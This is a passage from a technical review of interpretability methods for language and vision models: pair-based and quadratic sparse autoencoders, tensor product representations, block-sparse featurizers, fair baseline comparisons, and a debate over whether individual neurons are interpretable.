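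The latents' statistics have the same limitation. For instance, a full latent's frequency correlates better with the product of its parents' frequencies than with either frequency alone. Independent parents would produce this correlation whatever they mean. If each is active on a tenth of tokens, both will be active together on a hundredth.

The full latents are usually easier to label than their parents. In the published examples from four heads, 15 cases give scores for both a full latent and the parent that varies within the example. The full latent scores higher in 13 of them, and the average score is 0.89 for the full latents and 0.78 for the parents. One reason may be that full latents are active on fewer texts, since Kurochkin and colleagues found that rarer latents tend to score higher in general. Training also puts no direct pressure on the parents to be readable, because only their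 products enter the reconstruction. Someone trying to understand a latent through its parents will therefore often start from vaguer labels.

### Concepts without two parts

Every latent has two parents, even if its concept has no natural parts. For example, a latent for Monday should equal a, the strength with which the activation represents Monday. If one parent is a and the other stays at 1, the latent equals √a, so a strength of 9 gives 3 and a strength of 0.25 gives 0.5. With a fixed atom, the reconstruction is too weak when a is above 1 and too strong when a is below 1. If both parents equal a, the latent is exact, but it takes up a whole row and column of the grid.

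A head with lists of 4 and 8 has room for only four such latents among its 32. The remaining pairings in those rows and columns can be active only when Monday occurs with another concept from the head, which is useful only if the dictionary needs a latent for that combination. Heads with one base and one extension would avoid this restriction but would need two weight vectors per latent, twice as many as an ordinary SAE. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest learning the number and size of the heads during training, which would allow short lists for such concepts and longer ones where combinations are common.

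## Splitting activations into fillers and roles

KronSAE can mix up the parts of two combinations that occur together, and a plain sum of vectors has a similar problem with order. The vectors for the letters A and B have the same sum whichever letter comes first. Adding vectors for "first" and "second" doesn't help, because the total is still the same for both orders. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network that can tell 4 − 7 from 7 − 4 must somehow record which item is in which position.

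One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination of letter and position, such as "A first" and "A second". But this requires one vector for each letter in each position, and nothing shows that two vectors involve the same letter. Smolensky's tensor product representations instead build each vector from a filler vector for the letter and a role vector for its position.

### Binding and unbinding

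The representation is a sum of outer products,

H = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + ...

where f_i is the vector of the filler in role i. Suppose that A has the filler vector (1, 2) and B has (3, 1), and that the roles are r_1 = (1, 0) for "first" and r_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for "second".

| Sequence | Rows of H | H times r_1 | H times (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 2.6) | (1, 2) |
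| B first, A second | (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6) | (3.6, 2.2) | (3, 1) |

The two matrices differ, so H preserves the order. To read out the first letter, we multiply H by a suitable vector. For the first sequence, multiplying by r_1 gives the vector for A plus 0.6 times the vector for B, because the two roles are not perpendicular. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with r_1 and 0 with r_2, so multiplying by it removes the second letter and returns the first exactly. This is the dual vector of r_1, and the dual vector of r_2 is (0, 1.25). Dual vectors exist only for linearly independent roles, so with two-entry roles we can read out at most two positions exactly.

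Exact readout can make errors larger. The dual vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so an error in H can grow by up to 25%. If the two roles had a cosine similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the dual vector would have length of about 7.

A trained network has no reason to store H as a matrix in these coordinates. Researchers who look for such structure therefore add a linear map,

x = M vec(H) + b

where vec(H) lists the entries of H as one long vector, and b is a constant.

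### Directions with common factors

After this map, "A first" adds the vector M vec(f_A ⊗ r_1) to the activation, regardless of what else is in the sequence. The activation is therefore a sum of such vectors, and with a fixed list of fillers and roles, an additive decoder with one latent per filler–role pair can reproduce it exactly. The product within each vector combines an item with its position, not with other items, so it is not an interaction term like those in PolySAE.

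Unlike an SAE, a tensor product representation relates its atoms to each other. Before the linear map, the cosine similarity of two filler-role pairs is the cosine similarity of their fillers times that of their roles.

| Pair | Similarity to "A first" |
|---|---|
| A second | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| B first | 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 |
| B second | 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The rank-1 atoms of a bilinear autoencoder follow the same rule. M can change these similarities, but it preserves linear relations. If the filler vector for C lies halfway between those for A and B, then "C first" lies halfway between "A first" and "B first", and the same holds for "second". The fillers therefore have the same arrangement in every role, up to a linear distortion. For example, if the weekday fillers lie on a circle, they would form a circle or an ellipse in each role. An SAE cannot record this shared arrangement. KronSAE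 gives latents common parents, but their atoms can still point in any direction.

The factors don't restrict the atoms if the vectors have enough dimensions. When the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, all the outer products can be linearly independent, so M can map each pair to any vector. With fewer dimensions, the restriction is severe. For example, storing 1,000 words in 10 roles as separate atoms with 4,096 entries each takes 41 million numbers, while fillers with 50 entries, roles with 5 and the map M take about 1.1 million. Evidence for shared factors must therefore come from a fit with too few dimensions to store every pair separately, or from correct predictions about pairs left out of the fit.

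### From fonts to recurrent networks

Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model of style and content, developed around 2000, was an early use of such products in machine learning. It describes an observation, such as an image of a letter in some font, with one vector for the style (the font) and one for the content (the letter). Each pixel is a weighted sum of products of the two vectors' entries. For a fixed font, the image is a linear function of the letter's vector, just as a tensor product is a linear function of the filler when the role is fixed. Unlike a tensor product representation, which sums several filler-role pairs, the model uses a single style-content pair for each observation.

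In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues turned Smolensky's proposal into a method for analysing trained networks. They trained recurrent networks to compress each string of up to six digits into a single vector and then reproduce it. They then chose a role scheme, such as counting positions from the left, and fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map to approximate the network's vectors. To test a fit, they passed these approximations to the network's decoder, without retraining it, and counted how often it reproduced the string.

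For networks that read from left to right, this substitution accuracy was 0.87 when positions were counted from the left, 0.11 when counted from the right, and over 0.99 when both counts were combined. Networks that grouped the digits into a tree matched only a scheme based on tree positions. None of the six schemes matched networks that read in both directions, although these networks reproduced only 83% of the strings on their own.

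The method found much less structure in four models that encode whole sentences. On most tests, giving every word the same role, which discards word order, worked about as well as any structured scheme. The main exceptions came from judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a model that processes sentences as trees, a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vectors as for the originals 58% of the time when every word had the same role, and 76% of the time with tree roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these models learned a bag of words plus incomplete structural information because their training did not require more.

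### Squares and colours on an Othello board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for common factors among directions that other researchers had already found. They used OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. Its input contains only the moves, but a linear probe (a linear classifier applied to its activations) can classify each square as empty, holding a piece of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's piece. The probe has one direction for each of these three states on each of the 64 squares, or 192 in total.

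Lee and colleagues treat the squares as roles and the three labels, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe first maps the activation linearly to a matrix B and then computes the score for colour c on square s as

r_s^T B f_c

where r_s and f_c are learned vectors for the square and the colour. They trained the probe on the same labels as the linear probes. They also compared it with low-rank approximations of the linear probes, to check whether any compression of the 192 directions would do as well.

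| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear probes | 98,304 | 99% |
| The same, reduced to rank 120 | 84,480 | 99% |
| The same, reduced to rank 80 | 56,320 | 85% |
| Squares with 52 entries, colours with 2 | 56,582 | 99% |

The 42% saving in parameters is somewhat inflated because the linear probes have more parameters than they need. Adding the same number to all three scores for a square doesn't change the prediction, so two directions per square are enough. A minimal set of linear probes would need 65,536 parameters, which would reduce the saving to 14%. The low-rank baseline is also weak, because Lee and colleagues truncated finished probes instead of training probes under the rank limit.

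Multiplying out the factors gives a direction in activation space for each square and colour. When the square vectors had 64 entries, these directions matched the independently trained linear probes almost perfectly. Such a match had to be possible, because 64 entries are enough to store the directions for each of the 64 squares separately, and Lee and colleagues show that the probe is then just the linear probes in another form. The match was still close with 56 entries, which is more informative because 64 vectors with 56 entries each cannot all be independent.

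The probe also recovered some of the board's geometry, although its training labels didn't include which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the 52-dimensional square vectors were true neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. Lee and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations in which every square–colour pair had its own random vector. The variance explained fell to 24% with boards from real games and to 3% with randomly coloured boards, so some of the geometry comes from how pieces tend to be arranged in Othello.

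The probe's predictions do not determine the similarities between square vectors. Stretching all the square vectors along one axis and compensating in the map to B changes the angles between them but leaves every score the same. The shape in a plot of these vectors therefore partly reflects the training procedure. The comparison with the artificial activations is still useful because the training procedure was identical.

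To test for a causal role, Lee and colleagues changed one or several squares in the network's internal board and checked whether its predicted moves became the legal moves for the new position. For each square, they computed the change in B from replacing one colour's vector with another, and mapped that change back to the activation. Both this method and adding the ordinary linear-probe directions left almost no errors in the predicted moves. The experiment confirms that the network uses the board state, but it does not favour either description of that state. They chose the edit strength separately for each test case, which makes both methods look better than they would with a fixed strength. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products.

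### Replacing a language model's activations

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied the 2018 method, now named DISCOVER, to a much wider range of networks. They began with four architectures trained to copy, reverse or interleave strings of letters, with ten training runs of each. A role scheme that counts positions from both ends of the string gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 0.973 in the other.

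Two controls make it unlikely that the method fits anything it is given. Assigning every letter the same role worked poorly, except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant. Defining each letter's role by its neighbours fitted worse than defining it by its position counted from both ends, even though the neighbour scheme has 729 roles instead of 21 and therefore more adjustable parameters.

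McCoy and colleagues analysed the activation at the period that ends a list or sentence in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from this activation, then gave that network the fitted activation instead. The network reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly from either activation. It often reconstructed more complex sentences better from the fitted activations than from the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy was 0.71 with the real activations and 0.96 with the fitted ones.

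McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model approximates a symbolic structure that the fit implements exactly. But the fit also has the advantage of building each activation from the correct words and positions, so if the real activation represents a word only faintly, the fitted one restores it to normal strength. The result does show that the reconstruction network relies on something close to the fitted structure, since that network was trained only on real activations.

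The experiment on GPT-OSS-20b tests whether the model can use fitted activations to produce its answers. It covers arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning them into the passive. McCoy and colleagues kept the original activations for the fixed instructions and replaced those for the rest of the input with fitted ones, at every token and in every layer.

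In the best scheme, each token's activation contains one pair for that token and one for every earlier token. A pair's role combines the position of the token it represents with the position of the token whose activation contains it, so "spy" has different roles in the verb's and the object's activations. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Schemes where each activation represents only its own token did worse, so later parts of the model evidently need information about several tokens from one activation. The best scheme also has the most roles in five of the six tasks, though McCoy and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain its success.

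However, the roles come from a hand-written parser, which has already found the subject of the sentence or worked out which list belongs to the variable x. The experiment shows that a sum of filler–role pairs can carry the information the model needs to finish the task, but it doesn't show how GPT-OSS determines the roles.

### Editing one pair at a time

If activations are sums of filler–role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without affecting the others. To do this, McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for the old pair and add the vector for the new one. For example, replacing the 3 with an 8 in the problem −2 + 3 × −4 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. They can also keep the filler and change its role, which moves a word to another part of the sentence.

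| Edit in GPT-OSS-20b | Share of answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

Across 31 types of edit, the average was 0.903. Most edits change the activations of several tokens, because later tokens also contain pairs for earlier ones. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the token whose filler or role they were changing, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's own token and spread information about its position across other tokens.

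These edits are better causal evidence than the Othello experiment, because they can move an item to a new role and get the predicted answer. But they don't show that the pairs have common factors. The same edits would succeed if "clever, describing the subject" and "clever, describing the object" had unrelated vectors, as long as the fit had learned both vectors.

McCoy and colleagues address this by leaving some pairs out of the fit. For example, the strings used for fitting might include C in other positions but never third, and the fitted decomposition must then predict the activation for a string with C third. Success with one missing pair proves little, because its place could be inferred by elimination. With n missing pairs, a random guess at their arrangement is correct with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs.

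When larger numbers of pairs were missing, the fits did clearly better than this in every case except the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters and the arithmetic task in GPT-OSS. As a check, McCoy and colleagues built networks whose structure they knew. The fits predicted missing pairs when the network combined fillers and roles systematically and failed when each pair had an unrelated vector. These results are the clearest evidence so far that directions for one word in different roles are related. The fits needed an added penalty to generalise well in these tests, so an ordinary fit may store pairs separately even when the network doesn't.

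### Four methods from one equation

If a single equation describes the activations, it should also explain why other interpretability methods work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* derives four methods from it and tests them on strings of six tokens and on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", which use 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The fits explained 90–94% of the variance in three models designed to turn a sentence into one vector, and 64–74% in three language models.

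**Additive analogies.** If two strings differ only in their second token, all other pairs cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. The difference is the same for any two strings with the same substitution, so

(2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) ≈ (2, 5, 7)

where each string stands for its activation. In the networks trained on strings, the correct string was the closest match 99.2% of the time. Differences computed from the fitted vectors did at least as well.

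**Linear probes.** One can build a probe without training it by undoing the linear map M, multiplying by the dual vector of a role, and comparing the result with each filler vector. Each step is linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. In Qwen3-8B, the constructed probe identified the subject 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. In ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%.

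The method has to undo M, but for the networks trained on strings M has no exact inverse, because H has 4,096 entries and most of the activations have only 256. The paper uses an approximate inverse, which needs carefully tuned regularisation, and gives no principled explanation of why this inverse works.

In one recurrent network trained to reverse strings, a trained linear probe identified the first token only 59% of the time. Yet the network's decoder reversed 99.96% of the strings correctly when given the fitted sum of filler-role pairs. A sum of pairs is a linear representation, but the information the decoder needs from it may not be linearly accessible, that is, recoverable by a linear readout.

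The same steps produce a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 159 latents, one for each occupation as subject, each occupation as object, and each verb. Its latents distinguished sentences containing their assigned concept from those without it 95–100% of the time, compared with 73–98% for TopK SAEs trained without labels. The constructed SAE had the correct concepts built in, so the comparison mainly shows that the fitted directions are good detectors.

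The constructed SAE's reconstructions are weaker evidence. For Qwen3-8B, they explain 99% of the variance, while the fit used to construct the SAE explains only 71%. The SAE can do better because it computes its latents' strengths from the real activation, whereas the fit receives only the three words. Its decoder also approximately inverts its encoder, so apart from the ReLU, the SAE nearly projects the activation onto the span of its 159 encoder directions. Such a projection can reconstruct activations well even if they aren't sums of fixed pairs. Replacing the encoder directions with random mixtures of those directions would show how much of the 99% depends on the pairs.

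**Activation patching** copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and measures how far the answer changes. The paper computes the difference between the two activations from the fitted vectors for the old and new subjects, without running the model on both prompts. In all three language models, the effects of these computed patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary patching across layers and token positions.

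All four derivations would also work if every filler–role pair had an unrelated vector. The sentences contain 82 words in three roles. The filler vectors have 128 or 256 entries and the role vectors have four, so there are enough dimensions to store every pair separately. The paper takes the success of the constructed probes as a sign that probes for different roles use the same filler vectors, but with this many dimensions any set of probes could be written that way. Repeating the experiments with fewer dimensions than words, as Lee and colleagues did for squares, would test this interpretation directly.

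The paper's own test with missing pairs only partly fills this gap. The fits left out one pair at each of the six positions and still reached an average substitution accuracy of 0.94 on strings with at least one missing pair. If the strings are otherwise random, about 88% of them contain exactly one missing pair, which the decoder might place by elimination. For the sentences, the paper reports only the explained variance, which stayed at 0.95. But most of these sentences had two of their three words in familiar roles, so a large part of each activation was easy to predict.

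### Choosing the roles

In all the 2026 experiments, researchers specified the roles in advance. This is reasonable for a chessboard-like grid or a fixed sentence pattern, but most text has no agreed list of roles. An SAE needs no such list, so it is far easier to apply to ordinary text. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues trained a model to find the roles itself for recurrent networks that translate simple commands, but nobody has shown that this works for a large language model on varied text.

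A set of roles can fit a network's activations well even if the network doesn't use those roles. Counting positions from both ends can reproduce anything that counting from the left can, so it fits at least as well when training succeeds, even if the network ignores the distance from the end. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest simplifying a successful scheme until its accuracy drops, but they have not yet done so. For complex sentences, counting from both ends fitted the activation at the period better than grammatical roles did, whereas task-specific roles fitted GPT-OSS better when it was rewriting a sentence. The appropriate roles may therefore depend on the task and on which activations one examines.

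DISCOVER also can't show that a network uses the tensor product rather than another scheme for binding vectors. Several other schemes, such as holographic reduced representations, compress each filler–role pair into a vector no longer than the filler. All the major schemes are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network combines fillers and roles multiplicatively and adds up the results.

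Finally, the missing pairs were left out only of the fit, and had usually appeared in the networks' training data. A network could have learned a regular arrangement for familiar combinations and still mishandle a word in a role where it has never appeared. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it became the object. One could test whether the regular arrangement extends to such new combinations by editing the network's activation to contain the predicted vector for "hedgehog" as object. If the network then processed the sentence correctly, it could use the new combination but had failed to construct it.

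## Comparing a pair decomposition fairly with a sparse autoencoder

Few of the results so far compare a pair method with an SAE on equal terms. A decomposition usually reconstructs better if it has more active latents, a larger dictionary, more parameters, more computation or more training data, so a lower error is hard to interpret without knowing which of these were equal. Using products also makes it hard to match all five at once. For example, KronSAE with lists of 4 and 8 builds 32,768 latents from 12,288 encoder vectors, so it has fewer parameters than an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents.

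### What the published comparisons hold equal

| | PolySAE and SAE | KronSAE and TopK SAE | Bilinear autoencoder and TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | Same | Same | Nearly all against 32 |
| Dictionary size | Same | Same or larger | Probably the same |
| Parameters | 2.7% more on GPT-2 small | Fewer at the same dictionary size | About twice as many for composites |
| Compute | 20% more training time on GPT-2 small | Same | More |
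| Training data | Same | Same or more | Probably the same |

PolySAE comes closest to a matched comparison. On GPT-2 small, it has 688,130 more parameters than an ordinary SAE, enough for only 448 more latents. It also takes longer to train, and an ordinary SAE could train on about 60 million more tokens in the extra time. Neither addition seems enough for the ordinary SAE to close the gap in probing scores, but the cause of that gap is still unknown because Koromilas and colleagues did not train a version of PolySAE without the product terms. The 2,016 products that PolySAE forms from 64 active latents should not count as active latents, since the 64 values already determine them.

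KronSAE's comparison holds compute fixed, which suits a method designed to reduce compute. Someone who cares about memory or the number of latents to inspect would need a different comparison.

A fair comparison with tensor product representations must also match supervision. They are fitted using the words (fillers) and their roles, while an SAE receives only activations. It is fairer to compare them with a linear probe trained on the same labels. In the sentence experiments, the trained probes did at least as well as the probes built from fillers and roles.

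A comparison at equal settings is still unfair if the baseline is badly trained. In Claflin's joint comparison, the ordinary SAE had twice the error of an earlier SAE on the same layer. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) sets a better example. It improved its SAEs by training them on far more activations, without averaging the activations together first, before comparing them with a newer method on models that control robots.

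### Errors in x and errors in xx^T

An SAE's error measures its distance from the activation x, and a bilinear autoencoder's error measures its distance from the matrix xx^T. No fixed exchange rate connects the two. Let x have length one, let e be a direction perpendicular to it, and compare x̂x̂^T with xx^T for several reconstructions x̂:

| Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error in x | Lifted error |
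|---|---|---|
| 0.9x | 0.01 | 0.0361 |
| x + 0.1e | 0.01 | 0.0201 |
| 1.1x | 0.01 | 0.0441 |
| −x | 4 | 0 |

Suppose x is a unit vector and an SAE's reconstruction shrinks it by 10%. In the lifted space, xx^T becomes 0.81 xx^T, which gives a squared error of 0.19² = 0.0361. If the reconstruction instead adds 0.1e, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to x, the lifted squared error is 0.0201: 0.01 from each of two cross terms and 0.0001 from the ee^T term. Both reconstructions have an ordinary squared error of 0.01, but the lifted error is about 1.8 times as large for the SAE that shrinks x as for the one that slightly changes its direction.

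Dooms and colleagues correct for this in an appendix to their May 2026 paper. They write s for the squared error in x. If n is the squared length of x̂, the lifted error is

½(1 − n)² + s(1 + n) − ½s²

When n is close to 1 and s is small, this is about 2s, so the lifted error is roughly double the ordinary one. The comparison uses the exact formula, which gives 0.0361 and 0.0201 for the first two rows of the table.

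The formula also shows that, for a given s, the lifted error is lowest when n = 1 − s, where it equals 2s − s². A reconstruction has this length when its error is perpendicular to it, as in a least-squares fit. An SAE trained with a penalty on the sum of its latents produces shorter reconstructions, and when shrinkage is the only error, the lifted error is about 4s instead of about 2s. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it is a better baseline here.

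Training an SAE to reconstruct x also helps reduce the lifted error. If x̂ has cosine similarity c with x, the best length for x̂ is c in both the ordinary and lifted spaces. The errors are then 1 − c² and 1 − c⁴ respectively, so increasing c lowers both. By these formulas, the lifted error of 0.14 in the largest run by Dooms and Gauderis would correspond to an ordinary error of about 0.07.

That figure makes the bilinear autoencoder look better than it should, because its output X̂ doesn't have to be the outer product of a vector with itself. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be u or v, two perpendicular unit vectors, and the code is the same for both. An SAE's best output is (u + v)/2, which has a lifted error of 0.75. A bilinear autoencoder can output ½uu^T + ½vv^T, which has an error of 0.5. Its code contains no more information about the activation, but averaging the two matrices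 avoids the cross terms that come from averaging the two vectors. If X̂ is first replaced with the nearest matrix of the form x̂x̂^T, the average error rises to 0.75, the same as the SAE's. Applying this step to the trained autoencoders would make the published comparison fairer.

### Where the TopK baseline falls

Dooms and colleagues compare their three kinds of latent with a TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents, using Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of the three, atomic latents have the highest error, followed by composite latents and then unrestricted quadratic latents. After the correction, the bilinear autoencoders reconstruct better than the SAE in most layers and for most of the three kinds. The order of the three kinds stays the same across layers, so wherever the SAE beats one kind, it also beats any kind with higher error.

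The difference in the number of active latents is a simpler explanation for this result than the one Dooms and colleagues propose, that bilinear autoencoders can exploit structure in the interactions between an activation's entries. The SAE uses 32 latents per activation, while a bilinear autoencoder uses nearly all of its 8,192, and even the 2025 version with TopK needed more than 500. A fair test would plot both methods' errors against the number of latents kept, from 32 up to several hundred.

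The parameter counts also differ. Dooms and colleagues say they used the same hyperparameters for all their autoencoders. If that includes the baseline, its 8,192 latents use about 17 million weights, while the composite version stores two vectors for each of 16,384 base atoms, or about 34 million weights. The dense mixing matrix of the unrestricted version adds another 134 million. Training was also short, and hyperparameters that suit a bilinear autoencoder in a short run may not suit a TopK SAE.

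Dooms and colleagues attribute the higher error on Llama-3.2-1B to the larger lifted space. The TopK SAE also does much worse on this model, although it reconstructs x and has no products to learn, so something else must contribute, such as having fewer latents per entry or too little training.

### Giving each concept a block of directions

Block-sparse featurizers are also an alternative to quadratic latents, and they use no products. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced them in June 2026, and Fel and colleagues describe the basic version in a post accompanying the full paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). The method assigns each concept a small subspace, with the atoms grouped into blocks of fixed size. A linear encoder computes one coordinate per atom, with no ReLU, so coordinates can be negative. For each block g, it computes the length of the vector z_g of that block's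 coordinates, keeps the blocks with the greatest lengths, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the atoms of the remaining blocks, each multiplied by its coordinate. Training minimises the ordinary error in x.

One block with perpendicular atoms p and q is enough to capture the weekday circle in the strict sense. Its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ on texts with a weekday, and both are zero on other texts. The block uses one latent fewer than a bilinear autoencoder needs.

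The other two versions differ in their encoders, decoders and selection rules. One is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, and the other after the group lasso, a statistical method that penalises the lengths of groups of coefficients. On artificial activations built by adding points from known shapes, all three versions recovered the shapes. An SAE recovered them poorly, even when Fel and colleagues compared its best g directions with one block of size g. They report that removing the ReLU matters in every version, so the baselines should include an SAE whose latents can be negative.

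*Structuring Sparsity* includes the most systematic comparison of any method here. It trains each of the three versions on activations from the final layer of DINOv3, a vision model, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks per activation. Excluding combinations with more than 160,000 atoms or 400 active coordinates left 96 runs per version, or 288 in total. All runs used the same training schedule and data. Blocks of size 1 are close to an ordinary SAE, so those runs serve as a baseline. Because of the limits, dictionaries with 32,768 blocks have at most 4 dimensions per block.

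An active block of 4 dimensions could count as one active feature or as four active numbers, so Fel and colleagues compare description length, the number of bits needed to write down an activation's code. Two settings from the grid each have 16,384 atoms and 64 active coordinates. In one, naming 64 active atoms out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits. In the other, naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148. The coordinates take the same number of bits at equal precision, so the block code is shorter unless its reconstruction is worse. They report that blocks explain the activations better and have a lower description length. Nobody has published such a calculation for the pair methods. It would be especially useful for bilinear autoencoders, because their dense codes would take many bits.

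In DINOv3, one block is active on arches, and position within the block changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. Another covers the parts of a hand holding an object, from wrist to fingertips. In a video of a wolf, positions in the active blocks track the animal's tail, ears, face and legs. An SAE would probably split each of these across separate latents.

With blocks of size 16, the stable rank rarely exceeded 4, and Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. Stable rank is usually defined as the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction, so a block with variance 1 along one direction and 0.2 along each of the other 15 also has a stable rank of 4, although it uses all 16 dimensions. The selection rule also does not penalize extra dimensions within a block, so training may combine several ordinary features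 that often occur together. One could distinguish such a combination from a true multi-dimensional feature with the separability index that Engels and colleagues used on representations of weekdays.

### Steering within a block

Fel and colleagues also trained featurizers on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. One block corresponds to pretzels, and moving the activation within it produces pretzels with different twists and braids. Moving within a hat block gradually changes the brim angle, crown shape and orientation, and moving within a coffee block gradually changes the milk pattern, spoon and cup.

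These images are causal evidence that quadratic latents lack, because the model's output changes with the edit. But they don't show that learned blocks are better for such edits than simpler choices. Moving within the plane of the first two principal components of many pretzel activations might change the pretzels just as smoothly. The robot study supports the choice of blocks more directly, because it compares an SAE with a block-sparse featurizer that differs only in block size.

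### What a block expresses and what a product expresses

Blocks and quadratic latents have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Leaving out the bias, the squared length of a block's coordinates is

‖z_g‖² = x^T (W_g^T W_g) x

where W_g contains the encoder vectors of block g. The number that decides whether a block is active is thus a quadratic latent with no negative eigenvalues. In the weekday plane it equals p² + q², the same as the composite latent for the circle. A block-sparse featurizer uses this number only for selection and passes the signed coordinates to the decoder, which is why it can reconstruct x itself and say which day it is.

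A composite latent can also have negative eigenvalues, so its sign can separate two uses of a word, which a squared length can't do because it is never negative. The two uses could lie in different regions of a block, but someone would have to find the boundary between them. Because the atoms are matrices, one can also compare two dictionaries exactly from their weights, though individual latents are unstable, which limits what one can learn from the comparison.

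Neither method has a decoder in which one feature changes what another adds. In the opening example, x = a u + b v + ab e, a block with the atoms u, v and e reconstructs all four cases with the coordinates a, b and ab. The block uses a third dimension to represent the interaction, but does not record that the third coordinate is the product of the other two. If every pair among 100 features interacted, one block would need 5,050 dimensions to hold all the features and their products. A decoder like PolySAE's can add an interaction vector for features from different parts of the dictionary.

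An older vision model, InceptionV1, offers a possible test of whether products would help. Researchers had long known neurons and SAE latents in it that each respond to curves at one orientation. A single block covers all orientations smoothly. Besides coordinates that follow the angle θ, it contains ones that repeat every 180° and others that repeat faster still, known as higher harmonics. Since

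cos 2θ = cos² θ − sin² θ

the second harmonic is a difference of two products of the first harmonic's coordinates. The block stores both harmonics as separate dimensions, and a decoder with products could in principle generate the second from the first. An experiment that removed the second harmonic and asked a product term to restore it would test a pair decoder on a known structure.

### Neurons as a baseline

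Before training a dictionary on an MLP layer, researchers can look at the layer's own neurons. They largely gave up on these because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects V-shaped contours, though researchers had treated it as combining two separate concepts. He explains most other cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related features during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reports that later improvements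 in architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data.

The figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value. Neurons in gated MLP layers can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the audit, warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023, because the two figures measure different things.

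A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons now have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises this objection among others. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. A person or AI system looking for one description that covers a neuron's inputs will often find one, because a broad enough description covers almost anything. If neurons are special,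 the same search should succeed less often on random directions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include this baseline and also test whether descriptions predict when neurons are active. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture even if most of what a neuron does makes sense. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might serve a harmful plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. Labels for single neurons wouldn't reveal this, just as labels for single latents don't reveal how two of them act together.

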